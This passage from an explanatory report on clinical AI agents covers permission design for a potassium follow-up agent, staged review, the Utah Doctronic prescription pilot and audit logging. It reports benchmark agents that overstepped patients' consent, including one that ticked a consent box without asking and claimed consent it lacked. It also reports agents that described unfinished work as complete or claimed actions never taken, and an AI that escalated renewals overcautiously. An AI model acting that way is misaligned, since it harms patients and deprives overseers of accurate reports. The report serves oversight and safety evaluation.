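This is finer control than a user account normally gives. An account can stop the agent from placing orders, but it may not be able to restrict orders to outpatients whose sample was undamaged. The Clinical Harness is still only a design, worked out for nine skills in osteoporosis care. Xu and colleagues do not claim the skills are validated, and they acknowledge that no harness can make an unvalidated model safe.

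They treat autonomy as a limited permission that the hospital can revoke, rather than a lasting property of the model. This seems right, because the conditions that justified a permission can change while the model stays the same. For example, the laboratory might buy a new analyser, or the only doctor who read drafts carefully might leave. In their design, the hospital can restrict or suspend a skill after repeated overrides, falling performance or a safety event.

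Tang and colleagues also have their agent keep a ledger of what it may do, what it may act on, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified consent, change of scope or revocation can alter it. If a duty doctor signs 200 drafts in a row without changing a word, the agent may learn that its drafts suit her, but it has not gained permission to send the next one unsigned. This rule is worth enforcing in software because, in tests, agents have gone beyond the consent they were given.

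When someone revokes a permission, the system should also deal with work already started under it. Suppose that at noon the clinical lead revokes the agent's permission to draft orders. Forty drafts may still be waiting for signatures, and other tasks may have timers set for six. The system should withdraw those drafts, cancel the timers and return the underlying results to a doctor's inbox, because the patients still need an answer.

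### Five questions for each trigger and action

The hospital can work out a permission by taking one trigger and one action together and asking five questions.

1. **Severity:** How much harm follows if the agent acts wrongly, and how much if it does nothing?
2. **Reversibility:** Can someone undo the action before it affects the patient, and will anyone notice in time?
3. **Time available:** How long can the patient safely wait, and how long does an approval usually take at that hour?
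4. **Certainty:** How often are this trigger and the agent's reading of it correct at this hospital? Staff should use counts from past cases here, because a model's own stated confidence may be wrong.
5. **Intervention:** Who will see the action, and does that person have the authority and the time to stop it?

An action can be automatic if a mistake would do little harm or if someone will reliably catch and reverse it. An action should never be allowed if a mistake could do serious, irreversible harm and a safer action would bring most of the benefit. Most other actions need approval first, as long as somebody can give it before the delay harms the patient. If nobody can, requiring approval means in practice that nothing happens, so the hospital has to find another approver or a safer action that can run without one.

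The third question is easy to forget because requiring approval feels cautious. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, point out that tools which leave clinicians to interpret an output, choose the next step and carry it out may add to their workload. They would let kidney-care agents take some actions within permitted limits and pass other cases to clinicians. The paper is a conceptual review and does not test where those limits should lie. But each approval the hospital requires for a trivial action lengthens the duty doctor's queue and leaves her less attention for dangerous actions.

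When waiting and acting both carry risks, a simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the probability that an alarming result is real, *D* the harm if a real one goes unanswered, and *W* the harm of acting on a false one. Acting without approval does less expected harm when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Suppose, for illustration, that failing to act on a dangerous potassium result is 100 times as bad as a wasted trip to hospital. The system is then justified in calling the patient in if the result has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the proposed action is instead to tell him to stop a heart drug, and doing so wrongly is half as bad as failing to act on the potassium, that chance must be more than 33%. The formula assumes that acting prevents the harm and that no person will respond in time. If someone probably will, *D* is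 smaller and the case for the system acting alone is weaker.

### The potassium agent's permissions

The hospital originally let the agent only read, write drafts and queue them. Applying the five questions keeps most of these limits but adds a few automatic actions, which the AI committee would have to approve. The values and times below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Action | What decides it | Permission |
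|---|---|---|---|
| Result above the patient's cut-off | Read the chart; draft a message and a repeat-test order | Nothing leaves the queue | Automatic |
| Same | Place the repeat-test order | A wrong date could be dangerous, and a doctor can answer within hours | Approval first |
| Same | Send the message | Nobody can take it back once the patient has read it | Approval first |
| Draft unsigned after four hours | Move it to a second doctor's queue | Easy to reverse, and delay is the main risk | Automatic |
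| Day before a test that a doctor has ordered | Remind the patient | A mistake costs little | Automatic |
| Result of 6.5 or more, at any hour | Page the duty doctor, then others in turn | A false alarm costs minutes and a delay could be fatal | Automatic |
| Same, and no member of staff answers within 30 minutes | Play a recorded call asking the patient to come to the emergency department | Waiting is far more dangerous than a wasted trip | Automatic, with fixed wording |
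| High result from a sample marked as damaged | Close the case without showing it to anyone | Nobody would see a mistake | Never |
| Any result | Change or stop a prescription | A mistake could do serious harm, and a doctor needs to weigh the patient's other illnesses | Never |

The agent may still draft a note suggesting that the doctor review the spironolactone.

Moving an unsigned draft to another doctor may prevent more harm than any other action in the table, even though it looks clerical. If the first doctor is in a long procedure, the draft would otherwise wait until she comes out. The system should remove the draft from her queue when it moves, or both doctors might call the same patient.

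### A dangerous result at 3 a.m.

At 03:02 on a Saturday, the laboratory files a potassium result of 6.9 for an outpatient whose sample was taken late on Friday. The patient is asleep at home and could die with little warning if the reading is real.

Laboratories normally telephone a result like this to a clinician, and the agent should not replace that call. The agent pages the duty doctor at the same time, giving the value, the previous result and the patient's use of spironolactone. She doesn't answer. At 03:12 the agent pages the second doctor on call, and at 03:22 the senior doctor in the emergency department. Someone there is awake all night, so in most hospitals the sequence would end there, with a person in charge.

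On this night, a coach has crashed and every doctor is busy with the injured. If the agent needs approval before any contact with patients, it can do nothing more, and the patient sleeps on. He bears the risk of not being told, though he had no part in choosing that rule. A hospital may defend the rule by saying that software shouldn't wake people with alarming news.

The agent therefore phones the patient at 03:32 and plays a recording with wording the committee approved in advance. It asks him to confirm his name and date of birth. It then says that a blood result needs checking tonight and asks him to come to the emergency department without driving himself, or to call an ambulance if he feels weak or faint. It doesn't mention his drugs, because someone else may have picked up the phone. It also gives the hospital's main number, because a recorded call at that hour sounds like a fraud.

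The committee has approved the wording but not this particular call, so the call is an automatic action and the hospital is accountable for it as one. If the result turns out to be false, the patient has lost a night's sleep and perhaps been badly frightened. The agent does not treat or diagnose, so it cannot make the worst mistakes. If the patient doesn't answer, the agent has no other safe action and keeps paging staff.

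The agent also needs a limit on its calls to patients. A faulty analyser could report thirty dangerous results in an hour, and the agent would then send thirty frightened people to a department that is already full. If more than three such results arrive within an hour, the agent should stop calling patients and page the laboratory as well as the doctors. Hughes's question about how far an action spreads applies here, since each call might be reasonable on its own.

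### Where device law begins

Widening an agent's permissions can also change its legal status. US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, such as a laboratory value or a clinical note. It must also support or give recommendations to a health professional, and it must let the professional review the basis for those recommendations so that he or she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

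In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But the agency has treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption, on the grounds that a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis for a recommendation.

The potassium agent's daytime drafts may well qualify for the exemption, provided the approval screen shows the information they are based on. If the screen omits the note about a damaged sample, the doctor can't review that basis and the fourth condition isn't met. The recorded call at 3 a.m. almost certainly falls outside the exemption, since it gives a patient urgent advice without involving a professional. The automatic page is harder to classify. It resembles ordinary hospital messaging if it only passes on the laboratory's own warning,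 but not if the agent ranks patients by its own analysis of their charts. The hospital should ask the vendor in writing which of these uses the product is intended for, because a product that is lawful for drafting may need FDA authorisation before it can call patients.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, so an automatic page is compatible with it. But a hospital would have trouble claiming that it oversaw the agent if the only person assigned to do so was asleep when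 the agent acted.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. The potassium agent would probably fall under the later date as long as it follows outpatients, but the earlier date could apply if the emergency department used it to decide which patients doctors see first.

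## Testing the limits on action and widening them in stages

Setting the potassium agent's permissions does not guarantee that the software stays within them, so someone has to check. The safest place to start is a simulation, where the patients and clinics are invented and an unauthorised action harms nobody.

### What simulations have found

Patient advocates help people get care that a clinician has already recommended, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turns 47 real advocacy cases into simulations for AI agents. A typical case involves seven parties, such as clinics, insurers and suppliers, and the agent has to learn most of the facts by asking them. The benchmark checks each action against fixed rules as the agent takes it. The agent must have the required permission, must have confirmed the facts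 it relies on, and must not do anything the case forbids. A run passes only if the agent achieves every required outcome and breaks none of these rules.

Fourteen models worked through each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. They achieved every outcome in 921 runs but broke at least one rule in 254 (28%) of those. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Runs with every outcome achieved | Runs that also broke no rule | Cases passed in all three runs |
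|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 | 52.5 | 27.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0 | 52.5 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7 | 36.9 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3 | 49.6 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9 | 46.1 | 36.2 |

The benchmark has only 47 cases, too few to rank the leading models reliably. But a hospital that looked only at the first column would miss how often the models reached those results by an invalid route.

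Most of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent. In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid programme and was using an agent running on Claude Opus 5. He let it contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office. The agent ticked a box confirming that he had reviewed when the consent would end and how to revoke it, although it had never asked him about either. It then booked an assessment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and said he had signed a consent for this, but his consent covered only the primary care office. The agent could have asked him, and there was a valid way to get the scooter.

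The potassium agent could make the same mistake. A patient may have agreed to let the kidney clinic discuss his potassium results with his daughter. If the agent later leaves her a message about an appointment at another clinic, it has applied his consent to a disclosure he never agreed to.

Telling the agent the rule helps only a little. The agents could read a short guide to consent, and did so in 76% of runs. They still broke a permission rule in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the others. Successful runs that broke a rule took more steps than valid ones, so the agents were not taking shortcuts. These results support having the record system block forbidden actions.

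When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified sequence of steps, their pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. Following up a potassium result is a narrow job, so the hospital can write out the steps instead of leaving the agent to plan them. Of the final summaries that clearly described the case as complete, 32% came from runs that had not achieved every outcome, so the hospital should check the agent's work in the record system rather than rely on its summary. The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often human advocates break the same rules.

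In *PatientAgentBench*, Amazon's health AI team (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had simulated patients talk to an agent that could book appointments, manage prescriptions and arrange video visits. Ten models faced the same 1,200 scenarios, and a panel of language models scored the conversations on six dimensions, including safety, triage and helpfulness. Pass rates on triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Agents often carried out an administrative request without first asking about symptoms. The strongest models failed on clinical safety in 1% to 3% of cases, while the weakest often failed and claimed to have taken actions they had not taken.

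PatientAgentBench has no separate score for consent. The agent that booked the wheelchair clinic would probably have scored well for helpfulness and task completion, because it moved the patient closer to his scooter. The opposite failure is just as possible, where an agent has full permission to book a routine appointment but books one for next week even though the patient has chest pain. The hospital's own simulation should include both kinds of case. For example, a patient might reply to a blood test reminder that his legs feel weak, which can be a sign of dangerously high potassium. An agent that is only allowed to send reminders should pass that message to a person at once.

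### From silent running to sampled review

Real patients are less predictable than simulated ones, so an agent that passes simulated tests still has to be tested in the hospital. In silent running, the agent receives live results and saves its drafts to a file that the treating doctors don't see. The hospital later compares the drafts with what the doctors did. This comparison is cleaner than any made once doctors can see the drafts, because the agent can't have influenced their decisions. Where the two differ, a specialist can judge both plans without knowing which came from the agent.

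Silent running needs one exception. If the agent marks a result as urgent and no doctor has acted on it within a few hours, someone has to review it, because it would be indefensible to let a patient come to harm to avoid affecting the comparison.

The next stage is full review, in which a person approves each action before it takes effect. The potassium agent's orders start at this stage. Full review shows how the drafts affect the doctors, which silent running can't. In a looser version, suitable only for reversible actions, the agent acts first and a person checks every action soon afterwards.

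In sampled review, the agent acts and people check a share of its actions. This saves a lot of work, but problems take longer to find. Suppose the agent places 100 repeat-test orders a day and one in 1,000 is dangerously late (illustrative figures). Staff who check a random 10% will find a bad order about once every 100 days, and by then about ten bad orders will have gone out. They should therefore also check the actions most likely to have gone wrong, such as every order followed by an emergency visit.

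Before it sees any results, the hospital should decide what evidence would justify moving up a stage. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. Moving back should be easier than moving up. One serious event should be enough to move back a stage, and the clinical lead can already narrow the permission without waiting for the committee.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried to widen an AI system's permissions in stages. In October 2025 the state signed a twelve-month contract with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The contract was published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Under it, Utah does not enforce certain licensing rules while Doctronic's AI authorises prescription renewals.

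A patient first proves his identity and photographs the label on his medicine. The software checks the label against Surescripts' dispensing records. It then asks whether the drug is working, whether he has side effects, what else he takes, and whether his health has changed. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It sends the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the dose doesn't match the records, or the case is clinically complex. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back. The software is not allowed to start a drug or change a treatment plan.

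The contract lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and medicines for diabetes and blood pressure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes spironolactone and lisinopril, both of which can raise potassium. Doctors normally check potassium and kidney function in patients taking spironolactone, for the same reasons the potassium agent exists. Surescripts records show that a pharmacy dispensed the tablets, but they don't include recent potassium results. The AI asks whether the patient has completed his blood tests, but a patient can easily remember having the test without remembering the result.

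### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

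The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing and approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that the board's role is advisory and that the board may issue such letters only through public meetings.

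Other groups supported the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that renewal is not a low-risk administrative task. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

The May memo accepts part of the criticism, conceding that a patient's full chart matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. But it argues that doctors covering for colleagues often renew prescriptions after a brief look, and that Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without the prescriber. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a rule requiring a primary care chart would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The memo therefore recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their chart or accept a free video visit, and record the reason if they decline both.

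For some drugs, the memo proposes much tighter rules:

- Flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, should come off the list.
- Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel should answer questions about bleeding before each refill, have current laboratory values on file and see a physician at about day 90.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a recent blood test that covers potassium and kidney function.

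The memo proposes no such test for spironolactone, although the same reasoning applies. The state had checked the list with outside clinicians before launch, but the missing safeguards came to light only because doctors on the licensing boards publicly criticised the list.

### Whether a doctor checks each renewal

Press reports suggested that no doctor was involved. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), which relayed a Politico report, described renewals "without physician involvement". In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) made a similar claim. The Utah Department of Commerce encouraged this reading by calling the system "autonomous AI" in its launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

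These accounts describe what the contract eventually allows, while the state's reply to the board describes what was happening at the time. In January, Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) correctly reported that people would oversee the early renewals and the AI would later work alone. In August, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase and quoted Doctronic's co-founder as saying that doctors were still in the loop. So at least until then, a physician approved each renewal before the pharmacy received it, though the patient may never have spoken to that physician.

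The sources disagree on what each phase involves.

| Source | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, agreement | Review before sending, for the first 250 patients | Review afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Monthly review of 5–10% of renewals |
| Becker's Hospital Review | Review of the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class | Not mentioned | AI works alone in that class |
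| Utah Division of Professional Licensing | Review before sending, until the system is consistently safe | Review soon after the prescription goes out | Random sampling |
| Fierce Healthcare | Doctors review the AI's work | 10% sample | Random sampling |

The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total, not the widely repeated 250 per drug class. The difference is large because the agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If each patient renewed one prescription, 250 patients would average little more than one for each of the 192 drugs. The phase two discrepancy also matters, because a 10% sample would miss most of the errors that a review of all 1,000 patients could catch.

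The agreement lists what Doctronic will measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. Its plan also doesn't name an event that would return the system to an earlier phase. The state can change or end the pilot at any time, but it is unclear when it would do so.

### The first five months, per 1,000 requests

In May the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the sheet's main percentages, which are converted below to numbers per 1,000 requests.

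| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | About 655 | About 65, wanting more information such as laboratory results |
| Escalate to a physician | 280 | About 193 | About 87, judging the AI overcautious |

The physicians and the AI agreed on about 848 requests in 1,000. The 65 disagreements over renewals matter most for safety, because in a later phase those prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy before any physician saw them. The 87 overcautious escalations took up doctors' time and may have delayed patients' medicine.

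According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the AI's proposed renewals, leaving about 22 in 1,000 requests where neither accepted the renewal. But rechecking just the refusals can only raise the agreement rate. A fair test would also have sent some of the 655 accepted renewals to a second physician, who might have rejected a few.

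The percentages are also hard to interpret without the exact sample size, which Fierce Healthcare describes as small. If physicians had reviewed 100 proposed renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 96%. With 1,000 renewals, the range would narrow to about 89% to 93%.

### Why agreement does not prove safety

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and apparently saw the AI's recommendation before giving their own view. Reviewers who see a plausible answer first are less likely to look for a different one, particularly if they have many cases to clear. The duty doctor who signed the late repeat test for a potassium of 6.1 agreed with the agent, so her signature would have counted as a success if success were measured by agreement.

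Reviewers also judged each case on information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on spironolactone forgets to mention that another hospital found his potassium high last week. The AI approves the renewal, a physician who reads the same history agrees, and both miss the danger. *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah slide deck, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a fair standard for a difficult judgement, but a second doctor with the same incomplete history could make the same mistake.

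Patient outcomes would be better evidence. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the programme, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident by about three months into the pilot. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely.

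The absence of reported problems is weak reassurance when the people most likely to notice them don't know there is anything to report. Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber to a renewal (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), though it does send the refill to Surescripts. If that doctor later sees a patient with dangerously high potassium, she may not connect it with the pilot.

A hospital can get better evidence by having some reviewers decide before they see the agent's draft. It can also plant drafts with known errors in the review queue, block them from reaching patients, and count how many the doctors catch. If they catch 14 of 20, the review stops roughly 70% of such errors, even if the agreement rate is high.

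### What 250 clean reviews can establish

Suppose the physicians had reviewed 250 cases and found no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 250 cases, this gives about 1.2%. A system that fails in one case in 100 could quite easily complete such a review without a failure. At the potassium agent's 400 actions a day, a failure rate of 1.2% would mean almost five failures daily.

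| Reviews, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost none |

The second row corresponds to the agreement's first two phases together, counting one renewal per patient. Even after both phases, a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a good chance of going unnoticed. Reviewing 250 cases in each drug class would help less than it seems to, because the cardiovascular class includes flecainide, lisinopril and spironolactone. It could reach 250 cases through common blood-pressure tablets, with hardly any involving the drug that causes the harm.

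The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the bound for 250 clean reviews doubles to about 2.4%. It also assumes that later patients resemble the ones reviewed. Early users of an AI prescription service may well be younger and healthier than later ones, in which case even 3,000 clean reviews would understate the risk to later patients.

A set of 250 reviews is still useful because it would very probably reveal a fault that affects one patient in 20, and a system with such a fault should not advance to the next stage. But 250 reviews are not enough to justify removing the doctor where a rare mistake could kill.

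### Changes after the review

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability for patient injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it received at the start.

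Doctronic's plans lend some support to her second point. Its founders told Fierce Healthcare that they can "tune the system" to approve more requests in response to the overcautious escalations, and that they hope to add drugs, including some injectables, once the system has proved safe. Fewer needless escalations would help patients, but if the system's threshold is loosened enough to approve the 87 requests it escalated out of excess caution, it may also approve some of the 193 that physicians thought it was right to escalate. After such a change, the physicians' reviews would apply to an earlier version of the system, so the count of clean reviews should start again.

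The FDA has stayed out of the dispute. In January it declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue fell outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A former FDA chief counsel thought the agency might defer to the state or step in later. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that by July the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The agency's decision not to act isn't an approval, and Utah can't waive federal law on its behalf. The agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal rules.

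The state tightened the pilot. The State of Utah slides, online by early September, list an independent evaluation, the removal of one drug, stronger requirements on patients' charts and clearer terms on liability. They also list Mello as one of the state's advisers. In the slides, the state asks the medical board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots, which suggests that its interest in such experiments has not declined. The twelve-month agreement ended in late October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension the agreement allows. The independent evaluation will be more useful than the five-month figures if its reviewers have access to information that the AI did not collect.

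### Widening one of the potassium agent's permissions

Suppose the doctors want to stop signing routine repeat-test orders. The hospital should not hand all of them over to the agent, because the main danger is a test that comes too late. It could start by letting the agent order a repeat test for the next morning, and only for outpatients whose potassium is above the cut-off but below 6.0. The permission would exclude dialysis patients and anyone who recently started a drug that raises potassium. The agent could not choose a later date. The figures below are illustrative and assume 100 such orders a day.

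| Stage | Evidence needed to move up | Event that moves the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 300 runs with no order outside the permission and no misuse of consent | A failed run, once staff have found and fixed the cause |
| Silent running | 1,000 results on which a specialist, judging blind, finds no dangerous plan | A new model version or a change in what the agent remembers |
| Doctor signs each order | 3,000 orders with none judged dangerous, and all 20 planted errors caught | Reviewers miss a planted error, or sign faster than they could read |
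| Agent orders; a doctor checks all the same evening | 3,000 more orders, with every check finished before the blood draw | A dangerous order reaches a patient, or an evening passes without checks |
| Agent orders; staff check 10% and every case with an emergency visit | None, as this is the last stage | A dangerous order, a gap in the audit log or a new laboratory analyser |

If the agent fails a simulation run, the simulation starts over. After a model update, an agent at any stage past silent running returns to silent running, because the earlier counts came from the old model. If the agent gives a dangerous order, a doctor immediately goes back to signing every order, and the committee decides later whether the agent should move back further.

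These counts are feasible at this volume. The agent reaches 3,000 orders in a month, although a specialist who spends two minutes on each of the 1,000 silent results will need about 33 hours to review them. A small clinic with three such results a day would need almost three years to reach 3,000, so it should probably keep requiring the doctor's signature or pool its results with other clinics that use the same version and settings.

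Even after 3,000 orders with no dangerous ones, one order in 1,000 could still be dangerous, which could mean 36 a year at 100 orders a day. Review can't eliminate that risk, so the hospital has to limit the harm any single order can do. It therefore fixes the date at the next morning and still sends every result to the duty doctor. If the agent misses that a patient started spironolactone last week, the doctor can still see the new drug and call the patient in that afternoon.

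## Recording each action so that it can be reconstructed

If an order from the agent turns out to be wrong, the hospital has to work out how it came about, perhaps years later and without the doctor who signed it. The audit log gives the sequence of events, and the decision record adds what the agent relied on and under whose authority it acted. The hospital can collect both while the agent works, but neither would explain to a patient why the agent proposed a repeat test in a week instead of a day. The hospital has to work out that explanation afterwards, and with a language model it may never get a complete one.

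### An account of its own

Letting an agent work under a clinician's account is a quick way to connect it to the EHR, because the account already has the access it needs. The EHR's access log then shows the duty doctor opening forty charts during an hour she spent doing a procedure, and nobody can separate her accesses from the agent's. A privacy officer looking for staff who read their neighbours' charts gets hundreds of false leads, and the security team can't disable the agent without locking the doctor out. The agent can also do anything the doctor can, including prescribe, even if its written permission doesn't allow it.

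If the agent has its own account, the log attributes each access correctly, and the EHR can reject any access the agent isn't permitted. But the account doesn't show who the agent acted for. A person may give a task to one agent, which passes it to a second, which calls another program. Tallam points out that existing access systems usually keep only the most recent caller in such a chain, so the person who gave the task is no longer identified. Tallam proposes keeping the whole chain.

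When the potassium agent acts without a request from anyone, the record should name the trigger and the version of the permission that covered the action. Naming the doctor on duty would wrongly suggest that she had requested it.

US law already treats software as a possible holder of access rights: the HIPAA Security Rule, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, limits access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted it. The rule also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user's identity, and a check that a person or entity seeking access is who or what it claims to be. It doesn't mention AI agents or say outright that each needs a separate account. But a hospital whose agent runs under a doctor's login would struggle to show that it can tell the agent's actions from the doctor's.

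### Recording each call to the model

Even with its own account, the agent does much of its work outside the EHR. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) notes that EHR audit logs do not capture the use of AI models. The log may show that the agent opened the drug list, but not which version of the model read it, what instructions the model had, or which old notes it read with the list.

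MedLog is a proposed common record format modelled on syslog, which computer systems use to report events. Software creates a record each time it calls an AI model. The record has nine fields: a header with times and reference numbers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal material, the output, the outcome and any feedback. The user field names, at a minimum, the program that made the call and, where possible, the people behind it. For systems with lasting memory, the internal material field can hold a snapshot of that memory.

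The software opens the record when the call starts and adds details as they become available, so even a failed call is recorded. For the potassium agent, this lets a reviewer tell whether the model crashed while processing a result or never received it.

MedLog has run in four clinical deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam, which together produced about 3.1 million records. The tools in these deployments predict or report, and none drafts orders as the potassium agent does. But the Swiss deployment shows how such records can be used to check staff complaints. At the University Hospital of Bern, a model called BEACON warned intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. Staff complained of alarms just after admission, and records from 212 admissions confirmed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already watching the patient closely.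 The hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians.

The records also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. BEACON's risk estimate fell as a patient's last laboratory result aged from under two hours to over 22 hours, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor would naturally take a falling score as good news. The potassium agent's records should therefore include the age of each value it used.

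### What ClinGuard records

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, a paper from Duke University, describe a record built around a proposed action. In their design, an agent drafts the action and a separate program, the sentinel, checks it against fixed rules before anything happens. The decision record follows the action through these steps:

1. **Frozen input.** The system saves what it can see at that moment, with the time. The sentinel judges the proposal only against this snapshot, so information that arrives later can't make the decision look better or worse than it was.
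2. **Proposal.** The agent submits a structured action, with a source for each claim. The record also lists the options it rejected and the reasons.
3. **Rules.** The record names each rule the sentinel applied, its version, and whether the proposal passed.
4. **Verdict.** The sentinel approves the proposal, returns it for revision, or blocks it and refers it to a person.
5. **Approval.** The record shows who has to sign and whether they have done so.
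6. **Action.** It contains the exact action sent and whether it went through.
7. **Outcome.** It links to the measures that will show what happened next.

In the paper's worked example, a patient is leaving hospital for a nursing facility. A doctor orders the discharge at 14:02:11, and the system completes the first version of the record 59 seconds later. One rule requires a preadmission screening form, which is missing, so the sentinel returns the referral for revision and the system drafts a task to obtain the form. The record lists two facilities, one that has not confirmed it can provide the care and another that is outside the patient's insurance network. The case manager's signature is still pending. A reader can tell from the record why the referral stopped, without querying the language model.

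The example stores several inputs as links to the patient's record, and one of these is a search for his most recent creatinine result. The same search may return a different value next month. A code stored with the snapshot would reveal the change but could not recover the old value, so a hospital should keep the values themselves or links to fixed versions of them.

The published fields record the exact build of the sentinel, but not the version of the agent's language model or the memory entries the agent used. The omission is understandable because ClinGuard's rules do the checking, but either the model version or a memory entry could cause the potassium agent to produce a bad draft.

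Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on synthetic patients and old de-identified records, never in live care. They analysed 674 proposed actions under load, and none reached approval, partly because the data lacked the required forms. The approval, action and outcome parts of the record have therefore never recorded a real event. The link for writing to a commercial EHR has not been built, and the trial planned at Duke has not started. Three of the five authors are inventors on a pending patent for the system.

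The tests suggest that keeping such records adds little time. A typical transaction took about 25 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. Checking and recording took around a tenth of a second.

If ClinGuard can't write to its ledger, it authorises nothing. That is a good rule for repeat-test orders, which a doctor can write herself while the system is down. But the potassium agent should still send the 3 a.m. page about a potassium of 6.9, save the details locally and add them to the ledger later.

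### How a hash chain reveals changes

A record is weak evidence if someone can rewrite it without detection after an accident. ClinGuard protects its ledger with a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same code, changing one character produces a very different code, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same code. Each entry in the chain includes the previous entry's code. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

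| Entry | Content | Previous entry's code | This entry's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:11, agent proposes a repeat test tomorrow morning | None | A41C |
| 2 | 14:26, doctor changes it to today and signs | A41C | 7F09 |
| 3 | 14:27, laboratory receives the order | 7F09 | D2E6 |

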